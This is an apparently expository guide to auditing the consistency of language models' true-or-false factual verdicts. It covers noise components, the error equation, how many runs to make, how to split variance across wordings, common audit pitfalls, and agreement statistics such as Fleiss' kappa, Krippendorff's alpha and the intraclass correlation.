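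How an auditor should interpret a flip between two opposite verdicts depends on what holds the belief. If the model is the believer, a flip is one judge contradicting itself, which is occasion noise. If each conversation has its own believer, a flip is a disagreement between two judges, each of whom may be consistent. The user has the same problem either way, because they can't choose which judge to consult. If the persona matters, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that changes the character may also change the believer, so an auditor should not pool verdicts from products that give the same model different characters.

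### What to measure

The hidden-state and conversation readings have the best experimental support for capable models, and they are compatible because the hidden state can shift as the model reasons. The case for equating the verdict rate with a credence is much weaker. The verdict rate is still worth measuring whichever reading is correct, because it is the chance that a user who asks in a new conversation will get the answer "true". The other measurements an auditor should take depend on which belief the audit is meant to reveal.

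On the no-belief reading, the auditor measures whether the model passes a consistency test that includes indirect questions. The auditor has to fix the number of repeats in advance and report it, because more repeats make the test harder to pass. A model with a verdict rate of 0.9 gives three identical answers 73% of the time but ten identical answers only 35% of the time. If the auditor suspects an in-between state, it helps to record which wordings, and which facts mentioned in the reasoning, go with each verdict.

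An auditor who wants to interpret the verdict rate as a credence should sample at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded from sampling, or state that the provider's settings are unknown. The auditor also needs to test several wordings of each claim and separately count replies that hedge or decline to choose.

Treating the majority verdict as the model's belief requires enough runs to identify the majority. If a model answers "true" 60% of the time, ten runs produce a majority for "false" about 17% of the time and a tie about 20% of the time. With 101 runs, "false" wins only about 2% of the time. The results should include the size of the majority. Testing whether the verdict stays the same when the prompt includes other claims the model accepts would give some idea of its stability.

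A model's belief can't be observed directly, so an auditor needs to ask more than one kind of question to infer it. The easiest addition is to ask for a probability in a separate set of runs and compare it with the verdicts. For strong models, this probability may carry most of the information about the belief, but Smolin and Wilder's evidence for that comes from forecasts and diagnoses, and it may not hold as well for settled facts. Asking the model to make decisions or bets that depend on the claim would provide a further check.

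If each conversation forms its own belief, the auditor should run new conversations rather than repeat answers within one. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, 25 answers drawn from five pieces of reasoning estimate the model's average only about as precisely as eight answers that each have their own reasoning. An auditor who controls the model and can replay its reasoning can use branching to measure how much of the variation arises before the final answer. Many commercial services hide the reasoning, so the auditor can only start again from the question.

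## Designing a noise audit of factual verdicts

In a noise audit, several professionals in a company or court judge the same cases independently, and the auditor measures how much their judgments differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein set out the method in their 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*. It also works well for language models, although true-or-false verdicts need slightly different arithmetic from insurance premiums or prison sentences.

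### Audits of human judges

*Noise*, a magazine article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a longtime customer of a financial services firm who accidentally sent the same application file to two of the firm's offices. Employees in both offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but their quotes were very different, and the customer gave the business to a competitor.

In 2015 Kahneman measured this kind of difference deliberately, by giving a series of cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurance company. Executives had predicted that the prices would vary by about 10%, but the typical variation was 55%, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *our big problem noise*. Quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, for example, differ by about 55% of their average. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 executives in other industries how much variation they expected in expert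 judgments, the median answer was also 10%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*.

Criminal court judges and investment analysts also disagree with their colleagues. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* reports a study of judges in which the average sentence was seven years and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm whose analysts all valued the same company from the same accounts. Any two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average.

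Noise of this kind has several components. Level noise is a difference between judges' averages, as when one judge is harsher than another in every kind of case. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases. Two judges may be equally harsh on average, but one is harder on burglars and the other on fraudsters. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who might pass a longer sentence on a hot day. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, count occasion noise as part of pattern noise and give the relationship as

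system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

where each noise is a standard deviation, so its square is a variance. To separate occasion noise from the stable part of pattern noise, an auditor needs the same judge to decide the same case more than once. That is difficult with people, who may recognise the case. It is easy with a language model, where every run starts afresh.

### The error equation for true-or-false verdicts

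Noise is only one part of error. Over many judgments, as Wahid and colleagues set out,

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. For true-or-false verdicts, the left-hand side is simply the error rate. Take the Danube claim, which is true, and a model with a verdict rate of 0.6, and count "true" as 1 and "false" as 0. A correct verdict has an error of 0. A wrong one has an error of −1, whose square is 1, so the mean squared error is the share of wrong verdicts, 0.40. The average verdict is 0.6, which makes the bias −0.4 and its square 0.16. A quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 here. So

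0.40 = 0.16 + 0.24

The equation is exact at every verdict rate. For a true claim, (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p, which is the error rate. For a false claim, the bias is p, and p² + p(1 − p) = p, which is again the error rate.

| Verdict rate on a true claim | Error rate | Bias² | Noise² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

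An auditor who doesn't know the right answers can measure only the last column, where a model that is right nine times in ten gets the same value as one that is wrong nine times in ten. In *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions*, Ng, Reese and Zeneli repeatedly asked two models to predict the outcomes of legal cases. The models' answers varied little or not at all, but their accuracy was close to chance.

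The equation also doesn't guarantee that removing noise will reduce the total error. Averaging many numerical judgments reduces the noise and leaves the bias unchanged, so the total error falls. But a majority vote over true-or-false verdicts also changes the bias. If the claim is true and the verdict rate is 0.4, a single run is wrong 60% of the time (0.36 from squared bias plus 0.24 from noise). A majority vote over a very large number of runs almost always returns "false", so the noise nearly disappears but the error rate rises to nearly 100%.

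### Models as judges

Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that algorithms "will eliminate the noise", because a machine gives the same judgments as long as the algorithm doesn't change. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, wrote flatly that "algorithms eliminate noise". That is true of a fixed formula, such as one that computes an insurance premium from a driver's age and accident record. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, largely accepted Sunstein's theory but argued that public bodies could misuse algorithms if they ignored empirical and technical considerations.

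Unlike a fixed formula, a language model that samples its words can give different outputs for the same input. *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to treat these outputs as draws from a distribution. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* observes that evaluation software often still treats models as deterministic. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) notes that few benchmark studies try to measure the uncertainty in their scores, partly because repeated experiments take time and money.

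In an audit of factual verdicts, a claim corresponds to a case and a run to an occasion. The judge is a model version and everything else the auditor holds fixed, including the wording of the question. Verdicts from the same version under two wordings can therefore differ in the same ways as verdicts from two human judges.

| Type of noise | Among human judges | In a model's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
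| Level | One judge is harsher across all cases | One version or wording gets "true" more often across all claims |
| Stable pattern | Judges are harsh on different kinds of case | A wording raises the verdict rate on some claims and lowers it on others |
| Occasion | One judge decides the same case differently on another day | Fresh runs of one version, with one wording and one claim, disagree |

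A difference between model versions counts as noise in some audits but not in others. It is noise to users if a product splits their questions between versions without telling them, but it is useful information to a company deciding which version to buy. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes the distinction statistically, treating test items and wordings as samples from a larger population because the auditor could just as well have picked others. The model and the temperature are deliberate choices, so an auditor should report how much each choice matters instead of averaging over it.

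### Choosing claims and wordings

The audit should cover settled facts, obscure facts and contested questions, and report results for each group separately. One settled fact is that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. An obscure fact, such as the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century official, may still be easy to check in an archive. On a contested question, such as whether moderate drinking protects the heart, the auditor can measure noise but not error.

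Among claims with known answers, about half should be true and half false. A model that answered "true" to everything would be perfectly consistent, and it would score 90% if nine in ten claims were true but only 50% on a balanced set. A simple way to keep the balance is to write a false partner for each true claim, such as pairing "The Danube flows through four national capitals" with "The Danube flows through five national capitals".

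Easy claims will probably produce few flips. In one of Messing's tests, three models graded chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. They disagreed on only about 6% of the replies, and the whole analysis depended on those. An auditor can add hard claims, but then the overall flip rate depends on how many were added. If the auditor picked claims because they split in an earlier trial, those claims need fresh runs, since some will have split by chance. A precise result for the chosen claims also doesn't show that they represent the subject.

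The auditor then writes several question frames, such as "Is it true that ...?", "True or false: ..." and "Fact-check this statement: ...", and ideally puts every claim in every frame. The auditor can then tell whether a frame raises the verdict rate on all claims or only on some.

The wordings have to mean the same thing, and small edits can change that. Rewording the original claim as "The Danube flows through four capital cities" could make it false, because the Danube also flows through Linz, the capital of the state of Upper Austria. A model that returned "false" might then be right. A person should check every paraphrase, including those that a model wrote. Messing used a model to generate five wordings of each instruction and warns that they may be more alike than wordings by different researchers, in which case the measured effect of wording is a minimum.

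### Settings and conversations

Before the first run, the auditor has to decide which product to audit. Keeping the default settings makes sense if the aim is to learn what ordinary users get. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of answers about H5N1 bird flu, used a temperature of 1.0 for this reason. Web search, memory, the system prompt and reasoning effort should either stay the same throughout or vary by design. For example, search could be on for half the runs on every claim. If search is on for some claims and off for others, the auditor can't separate its effect from differences between the claims.

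Some default settings are impossible to find out. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) handled this by sending no sampling settings and recording the providers' defaults as unknown. It also noted that one of its systems, sonar, searches the web by default.

Each run starts in a new conversation, and the auditor also chooses when to make the runs. The lottery study made 200 calls to each system within three minutes on one morning, while the H5N1 study left 60 seconds between runs of the same prompt. The provider is unlikely to change the model during a short window, but the results capture only the conditions of those minutes. Runs spread over a week better reflect what users experience. In either case, the auditor should shuffle the order of the calls. If all the runs for one wording came on Monday and all the runs for another on Tuesday, an update on Monday night would look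 like an effect of wording.

### From replies to verdicts

An auditor can tell the model to end its reply with "true" or "false", which makes the verdict easy to extract, but most people don't ask questions this way. Free-form replies are more realistic, but a person or another model must read each one and decide which verdict it contains. The auditor should write the rules for this before the runs begin, including how to classify replies such as "mostly true", "true until 2019" and "probably". One workable rule is to count "probably true" as "true" and record the hedge in a separate column.

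The auditor includes replies with no verdict in the total when computing the verdict rate, and reports their share. It also helps to recompute the results without them. In *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol for repeatedly asking models to recommend brands, Żatuchin (2026) got 136 empty answers out of 3,750, and all 136 came from one model. Differences between combinations of model and question accounted for 83.8% of the variance when Żatuchin treated the empty answers as missing, and 80.7% when they counted as answers that named no brands. The choice made little difference here, but it would matter more if a model often declined to answer.

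An empty reply may mean that a model ran out of output space, not that it refused to answer. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, allowed only enough output for a short score. Models that reason first sometimes used up that limit and returned nothing, so a grader dropped out of the results even though the reported design still included it. An auditor should count empty replies separately from refusals, raise the output limit and run those questions again.

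### What to log

According to *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), researchers should report the exact model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the software and the date of access. The log should record both the model name the auditor requested and the name the provider's system returned, because the two can differ. It should also keep every reply in full, so that the auditor can correct extraction mistakes without paying for new runs.

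Details left out of the records can't be recovered later. The files for one set of answers that Żatuchin reanalysed contained neither the temperature nor the model version. One manuscript gave the temperature as 0.3 and another as 0.7, and the records don't show which is right.

Logged times also help an auditor detect unannounced changes by the provider. Żatuchin recommends splitting the runs into an earlier and a later half and testing whether the results differ. For verdicts, the auditor compares the two halves' verdict rates on each claim, then their averages over all claims. A clear difference suggests that something changed during the audit, in which case the auditor should report each half's results separately.

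### How many runs

The number of runs needed depends on what the auditor wants to find. One aim might be to find out whether a model ever contradicts itself on a claim. If the rarer verdict appears with probability q in each run, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and the audit records the claim as unanimous. For a verdict that appears 10% of the time, this probability is 0.59 with 5 runs, 0.35 with 10 and 0.04 with 30.

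By the same formula, the opposite verdict could still have a rate as high as 45% after five identical verdicts, at 95% confidence. The limit falls to 26% after 10 identical verdicts and to just under 10% after 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing a verdict at least once, an auditor needs 29 runs if its rate is 10%, 59 if it is 5% and 299 if it is 1%. The H5N1 study's 30 runs per prompt would usually be enough to find an answer with a 10% rate but not one with a 1% rate.

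Estimating the verdict rate also takes many runs. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the verdict rate and n is the number of runs. At a verdict rate of 0.6, it is 0.15 with 10 runs, 0.09 with 30 and 0.05 with 100. Comparing two conditions takes even more runs, because both rates are uncertain. Żatuchin simulated audits that compared how many brands a model named under two conditions. With five runs per condition, the main test detected a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs per condition. These figures are only a rough guide for verdicts, because the simulations used brand counts.

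Żatuchin had originally recommended fixed numbers of runs, with 15 enough for good reliability. The revised paper withdraws them, because the reliability figures behind them had come from synthetic data that a later step in the analysis notebook substituted for the real files. In their place it offers a rule based on a small pilot:

n = 4 × (variance between runs) / (variance between the things compared)

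This gives a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in the averaged results reflects real differences. For 250 different questions put to three models, the two variances were 0.080 and 0.414, so one run was enough. For five versions of a single question about gifts, the answers hardly differed between versions, so the rule gave 56 runs, and the uncertainty range around that number had no finite upper limit.

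For factual verdicts, the rule can give far too few runs if the auditor mainly wants to find flips. Suppose the variance between claims is 0.16 and the variance between runs is 0.08. The rule then gives two runs, which would separate the claims that usually get "true" from those that usually get "false" but would miss a 10% minority verdict 81% of the time. An auditor who wants to find unstable claims should use the detection formula instead. With either method, it is best to set the number of runs after the pilot and keep to it, because stopping as soon as a flip appears distorts the verdict rate.

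### Splitting the variance

Thirty runs with one wording show how much verdicts vary under that wording, but not what would happen under another. Generalizability theory helps an auditor decide how to divide the budget. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) explain in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* that the theory divides measurement error into components such as raters, tasks and occasions. They used it to compare two human raters with seven AI raters on 120 essays by learners of Chinese. A generalizability study, or G study, estimates how large each component is. A decision study, or D study, uses those estimates to predict the error of untried designs.

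Messing adapts the theory to language models. For a single model at fixed settings, a simplified version for verdicts is

variance of a verdict = σ²(claim) + σ²(wording) + σ²(claim × wording) + σ²(run)

The claim variance is large when some claims usually get "true" and others usually get "false", as they should in a balanced set. The wording variance is level noise, and it is large when some frames get "true" more often across all claims. The claim-by-wording variance is pattern noise, and it is large when the effect of a frame depends on the claim. The run variance is occasion noise. Run 3 on one claim has nothing in common with run 3 on another, so there is no separate claim-by-run interaction to estimate. If the auditor spreads the runs over several days, however, day can be a separate component.

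For true-or-false verdicts, the run variance is the average of p(1 − p) over all combinations of claim and wording, where p is the verdict rate. If the model gives the same verdict on every run for half the combinations and has a verdict rate of 0.8 on the other half, the run variance is the average of 0 and 0.16, or 0.08.

An auditor can estimate the claim-by-wording variance by subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance across wordings. Suppose a pilot has four runs for each combination, and the observed verdict rates for one claim typically have a variance of 0.04 across wordings. Four runs give only a rough verdict rate, so with a run-to-run variance of 0.08, chance accounts for 0.08 / 4, or 0.02. If no wording raises or lowers the verdict rate on claims in general, the remaining 0.02 is the claim-by-wording variance. Its square root is about 0.14, so a claim's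 verdict rate typically moves by about 14 percentage points when the wording changes. Statistical software can estimate all the components together, and Messing uses a standard method called restricted maximum likelihood.

### Choosing a design

Suppose the budget allows 12 calls per claim. With W wordings and R runs of each, the error variance of a claim's estimated verdict rate is

σ²(claim × wording) / W + σ²(run) / (W × R)

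The run part is 0.08 / 12 however the auditor divides the calls. The wording part falls as the number of wordings rises.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Wording part | Run part | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

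Twelve wordings run once each give less than a third of the error variance of one wording run 12 times. Even unlimited runs of one wording would leave an error variance of 0.02, more than twice that of the twelve wordings. This comparison assumes that the auditor wants the verdict rate over all reasonable ways of asking. If every user of a product sends the same fixed prompt, only that prompt matters, and all 12 calls should use it. The calculation also leaves out any tendency of a wording to raise or lower the rate of "true" verdicts across all claims. Including it would add σ²(wording) / W to the error variance and strengthen the case for several wordings.

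The most precise design runs each wording only once, so the auditor can't tell whether two opposite verdicts differ because of the wording or by chance. The pilot therefore needs repeated runs of each wording, even if the main audit does not. Messing suggests at least 30 items, two wordings and three runs of each, or 180 calls, to find out which component of the variance is largest. Three wordings and five runs of each, or 450 calls, give usable estimates of the components.

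If the auditor wants a single average, such as the model's accuracy over all claims, adding claims usually helps more than adding runs. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for 43.4% of the variance and wording for only 0.5%. Running each question three times wasted two-thirds of the calls. It was better to ask every available question once and use the remaining calls for new wordings. Because the test has verifiable answers, it is a closer guide to fact-checking than Messing's safety study, where disagreement between grading models accounted for 44% of the variance.

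Extra calls soon bring little further benefit. In the safety study, using three wordings and three graders instead of one of each took nine times as many calls and reduced the standard error by 49%. The full design, with five wordings, three graders and eight repeats, took 120 times as many calls as the simplest one and reduced the error by only another 3%.

Omitting a variance component makes results look more precise than they are. Conventional 95% confidence intervals, which ignore variance from wording and graders, contained the right value only 80% of the time in the safety study and 49% of the time in a study of political ideology. Adding items makes this worse, because the interval shrinks while the error from using a single wording stays the same.

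With true-or-false data, percentages of variance also depend on how common each answer is. About 94% of the safety judgments were "safe", and using another equally standard statistical model raised the graders' share of the variance from 44% to 87%, although the order of the components stayed the same. An auditor should therefore publish the verdict rates and absolute variances along with the percentages, and not expect the same percentages from another set of claims.

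### How audits go wrong

An audit with one run per claim can't measure run variance, so its results are easy to misinterpret. Suppose an auditor checks 200 claims once before an update and once after, and 30 verdicts change. The update may not be the cause. Two fresh runs on the same claim return opposite verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the run variance. With a run variance of 0.08, about 32 of the 200 verdicts would change even if the model stayed the same. Anand examined 628 research papers and found that fewer than one in four reported whether their evaluation was run more than once.

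Repeated calls measure run variance only if they reach the model. Anand sent requests through a gateway, a service that passes them on to different providers. The gateway answered 99.8% of the repeated calls with exact copies of replies it had stored earlier, so the run variance appeared to be zero. Anand discovered the problem because the log included each response's identifier. An auditor who finds no variation at an ordinary temperature should check for stored replies before concluding that the model is stable.

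Errors by the scoring tool can make a stable model look noisy. Suppose a model returns "true" in all 30 runs on every claim, but the program that extracts verdicts misreads 5% of replies at random. All 30 extracted verdicts would be "true" for only about 21% of claims (0.95³⁰), so the audit would report disagreement on the other 79%. Even a 1% error rate would produce false disagreement on about a quarter of claims.

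Żatuchin's corrections include errors of this kind. One analysis relied on a field that turned out to count how often the word "Research" appeared in each answer. Another searched for the letters "ey" to find mentions of the accounting firm EY, so it also matched words like "they" and "money". It counted 2,912 of 3,750 answers as mentioning the firm, while a corrected search found 437. A program that extracts verdicts by searching for "true" would similarly misread "untrue" and "it is not true that".

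A language model is better at reading such sentences, but it adds its own noise. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) tested five widely used models as graders and found that they scored identical inputs inconsistently. An auditor can measure this noise by having the grader score the same saved replies several times. Because the replies don't change, any variation in the scores must come from the grader. Checking a sample by hand then shows how often the grader is consistently wrong, which repeated scoring can't reveal.

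Adding more claims won't correct for a scorer that treats some models differently from others. Anand calculated that on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, scores from a single grading model could not reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of questions. The effect should be smaller in a fact-checking audit, because picking out a true-or-false verdict is much easier than grading an essay, but the only way to know is to try a second scorer.

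An audit's main finding can also depend on a single condition. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) revised an earlier study of what models wrote about 20 brands. In that study, a program scored 12,933 answers in eight languages from three providers as negative, neutral or positive. Language accounted for 26.49% of the variance in the scores and brand for only 1.46%, so the language of the question seemed to matter far more than the brand.

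Żatuchin then repeated the analysis without the English answers, and the share for language fell to 5.07%. Removing any one of the other seven languages instead left it between 26.8% and 28%. The scoring program had rated 36.48% of English answers as negative, compared with 0.68% of the rest. The models may have written more critically in English, or the program may have scored English differently, since it was trained on tweets and English was the only one of the eight languages in its documented sentiment training data. The study can't separate the two explanations because nobody had checked the scores against human readings.

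The percentages were easy to misread. When English was excluded, brand's share of the variance rose from 1.46% to 2.23% because the total variance fell even more than the variance between brands, which fell by almost half. The unexplained remainder, 69% of the variance in the full data, did not isolate noise between runs. It also included every interaction, because 12 of the 15 prompts ran only once for each combination of brand, language and provider. The earlier version of the paper had used the three repeated prompts to recommend how auditors should divide their budgets, but Żatuchin withdrew that advice. The three prompts asked for a description of the brand, its strengths and weaknesses, and a recommendation, so they were different tasks rather than different wordings of one task.

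To repeat the check that exposed the problem, an auditor can leave out each model, wording and group of claims in turn and recalculate the results, which requires no new runs. If one omission changes the main finding, the auditor should read a sample of the omitted replies before deciding whether the model or the scoring is responsible.

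## Measuring agreement between repeated verdicts

An audit produces a table of verdicts, with a row for each claim and a column for each run. Doctors, psychologists and content analysts have long used similar tables, with a column for each person who read the same X-rays or coded the same newspaper articles. The statistics they use to summarise agreement also work on runs. But some of the most popular ones depend on the choice of claims as much as on the model, and none of them measures accuracy.

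### Runs as raters

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave language models tasks such as checking a summary against its source article. They ran each model three times and treated the runs as three raters. They call the agreement between the runs "self-reliability". Medical researchers call it intra-rater reliability, because it concerns one rater's repeated judgments.

Cohen's kappa, probably the best-known agreement statistic, compares two particular raters and takes into account how often each one says "true". This suits two doctors, one of whom may be more inclined to diagnose a fracture. But a model's runs aren't matched from one claim to the next, so the statistic should treat them as interchangeable and pool them all, as Fleiss' kappa does. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) explains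 that Fleiss' kappa assumes the raters are a random sample from a larger population. That assumption fits runs rather well, and probably better than it fits radiologists chosen because they were available.

The treatment also assumes that the runs are independent. Even when they are, agreement among five runs of one model is much weaker evidence that a verdict is right than agreement among five doctors is for a diagnosis. The runs share the same weights and gaps in knowledge, while the doctors trained in different places and make different mistakes.

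### Agreement with itself, with other models and with the truth

A model's agreement with itself, its agreement with another model and its agreement with the correct answers are separate quantities, and a high value for one doesn't guarantee a high value for the others. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured something close to all three in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They used an open Google model, Gemma 4 31B, to score 10,486 messages from online discussions of public policy. The model first classified each message as relevant to the policy or off-topic, a two-way choice like a verdict.

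Gemma's three runs all agreed on 98.9% of the messages. Gemma's majority decision matched that of a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 95.1%. On a sample of 108 messages, Gemma's decision matched the majority of three human raters in 93.5% of cases. All three raters agreed on only 84.3% of that sample, so the human majority is an imperfect substitute for the truth.

For factual claims, the auditor can often look up the answer and measure the model's accuracy, which is better than measuring its agreement with a human majority. Agreement between two models is a poor substitute for accuracy, because both may have learned the same popular misconception.

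### Unanimity and pairwise agreement

A small invented audit shows how the statistics work. The auditor runs each of six claims five times, and the model returns a definite verdict every time.

| Claim | "True" verdicts | "False" verdicts | Agreeing pairs of runs (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

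Four of the six claims got the same verdict on every run, so unanimity is 67%. This is the easiest figure to explain to an outsider, but extra runs tend to lower it. Figures from two audits are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of runs.

Pairwise agreement avoids this problem. It is the share of pairs of runs on the same claim that return the same verdict. If x of the n runs on a claim return "true", its pairwise agreement is

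[x(x − 1) + (n − x)(n − x − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

For claim 5, pairwise agreement is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 0.4. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) used the same measure for how often a model produced the same logical formula in five attempts. Averaged over the six claims in the table, pairwise agreement is 50 / 60, or 0.83. The other 10 pairs are flips, so two runs on a randomly chosen claim return opposite verdicts 17% of the time. More runs make this figure more precise without raising or lowering it on average.

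With five runs and two possible verdicts, the lowest possible pairwise agreement is 0.4, because the most even split, three against two, still leaves four agreeing pairs out of ten. Verdicts chosen by coin toss would average 0.5.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement can be high simply because one verdict is common. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of two raters who both use the same one of two labels 95% of the time. They would agree on about 90.5% of cases even if they chose labels at random at those rates, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

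Fleiss' kappa compares the observed pairwise agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₑ = s² + (1 − s)², and s is the share of all verdicts that are "true". Here 22 of the 30 verdicts are "true", so s is 0.733. Two verdicts drawn at random from the whole table would both be "true" with probability 0.538 and both be "false" with probability 0.071, which makes Pₑ 0.609. Kappa is (0.833 − 0.609) / (1 − 0.609), or 0.57. A kappa of 1 means that the runs always agree. A kappa of 0 means that two runs on the same claim agree no more often than two verdicts taken from anywhere in the table.

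Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, presents it as a measure of how far researchers can trust data that observers or instruments have produced. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed share of disagreeing pairs and Dₑ is the share expected by chance. In the example, Dₒ is 10 / 60, or 0.167. To find Dₑ, we draw two different verdicts from the 30, without putting the first one back. They disagree with probability 2 × 22 × 8 / (30 × 29), or 0.405. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.167 / 0.405, or 0.59.

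*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that, for a complete table of true-or-false verdicts, Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa differ only in how they calculate chance agreement. Both use the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the table match, but for kappa, the first verdict is put back before the second is drawn. With thousands of verdicts, alpha and kappa are practically equal.

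Alpha has an advantage over Fleiss' kappa when some verdicts are missing, because it can use any claim with at least two verdicts. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of verdicts for every claim, so the auditor would have to discard every claim with a missing verdict. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) compared the two measures on simulated data with missing ratings. In one scenario, five raters sorted 100 cases into two categories, and the researchers deleted half of the ratings at random. Alpha was off by less than 1% on average, while Fleiss' kappa was about 26% too low.

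But a model probably withholds verdicts more often on claims where its verdicts would have split, so leaving those runs out would make it look more consistent than it is. As with the verdict rate, the auditor should compute alpha both with those runs excluded and with "no verdict" counted as a third category.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, comes from the analysis of numerical scores, but it also works for verdicts if "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0. It is the share of the variance in verdicts that comes from differences between claims:

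ICC = σ²(claim) / [σ²(claim) + σ²(run)]

In the example, the run variance is 0.083, half the flip rate. The claims' average verdicts are 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, which have a variance of 0.155. Some of that variance is due to chance, because each average comes from only five runs, so we subtract 0.083 / 5 and get a claim variance of 0.138. The ICC is 0.138 / (0.138 + 0.083), or 0.62. For true-or-false verdicts, the ICC measures nearly the same thing as kappa and alpha, and the three converge as the number of claims grows.

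The ICC has several versions, and Geijer and colleagues warn that a reported value can't be understood unless the researcher says which one it is. The version above is the one-way, single-rater ICC. "One-way" means the raters may differ from case to case, as runs do. "Single-rater" means the result describes one run, which is normally all a user sees. Estimation methods also differ. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the variance of the averages without subtracting the part due to chance. Their method would give 0.65 here instead of 0.62, but it makes little difference in their own study, which ran most questions 64 times.

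### When nearly every verdict is "true"

Suppose the model had returned "true" instead of "false" on all five runs of claim 6, with nothing else changed. Its verdicts on that claim would still be unanimous.

| Statistic | Claim 6 always "false" | Claim 6 always "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all verdicts that are "true" | 73% | 90% |
| Unanimity | 67% | 67% |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.83 | 0.83 |
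| Fleiss' kappa | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.62 | 0.12 |

A user who asks twice is no more likely to get opposite verdicts than before, but kappa has fallen sharply because 27 of the 30 verdicts are now "true". This raises chance agreement to 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, just below the observed agreement of 0.83. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox.

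Menzner and Leidner suggest calculating the lowest possible agreement given how common each answer is. With 27 "true" verdicts spread over six claims, pairwise agreement is lowest, at 0.80, when the three "false" verdicts fall on three different claims. The observed 0.83 is less impressive than it looks because it is close to that minimum. With 22 "true" verdicts, agreement could have fallen to 0.53.

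A low kappa in this situation means that the verdicts hardly depend on the claim. Whether that is a fault depends on the correct answers, which the formula doesn't use. If all six claims are true, the model should return "true" every time, so its verdicts shouldn't depend on the claim. If half of the claims are false, the same low kappa reflects a serious problem, because the model says "true" to nearly everything. If all 30 verdicts are "true", pairwise agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, because the formula gives 0 divided by 0.

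The same replies can produce both columns of the table. Suppose claims 1 to 5 are true and claim 6 is false, and the model returns "false" on all five runs of claim 6. An auditor who records the verdicts gets "true" counts of 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 0, and a kappa of 0.57. An auditor who marks each reply right or wrong gets "right" counts of 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 5, and a kappa of 0.07. Pairwise agreement is 0.83 in both cases. A kappa computed from verdicts can't be compared with one computed from right-or-wrong marks, so an auditor has to state which was used.

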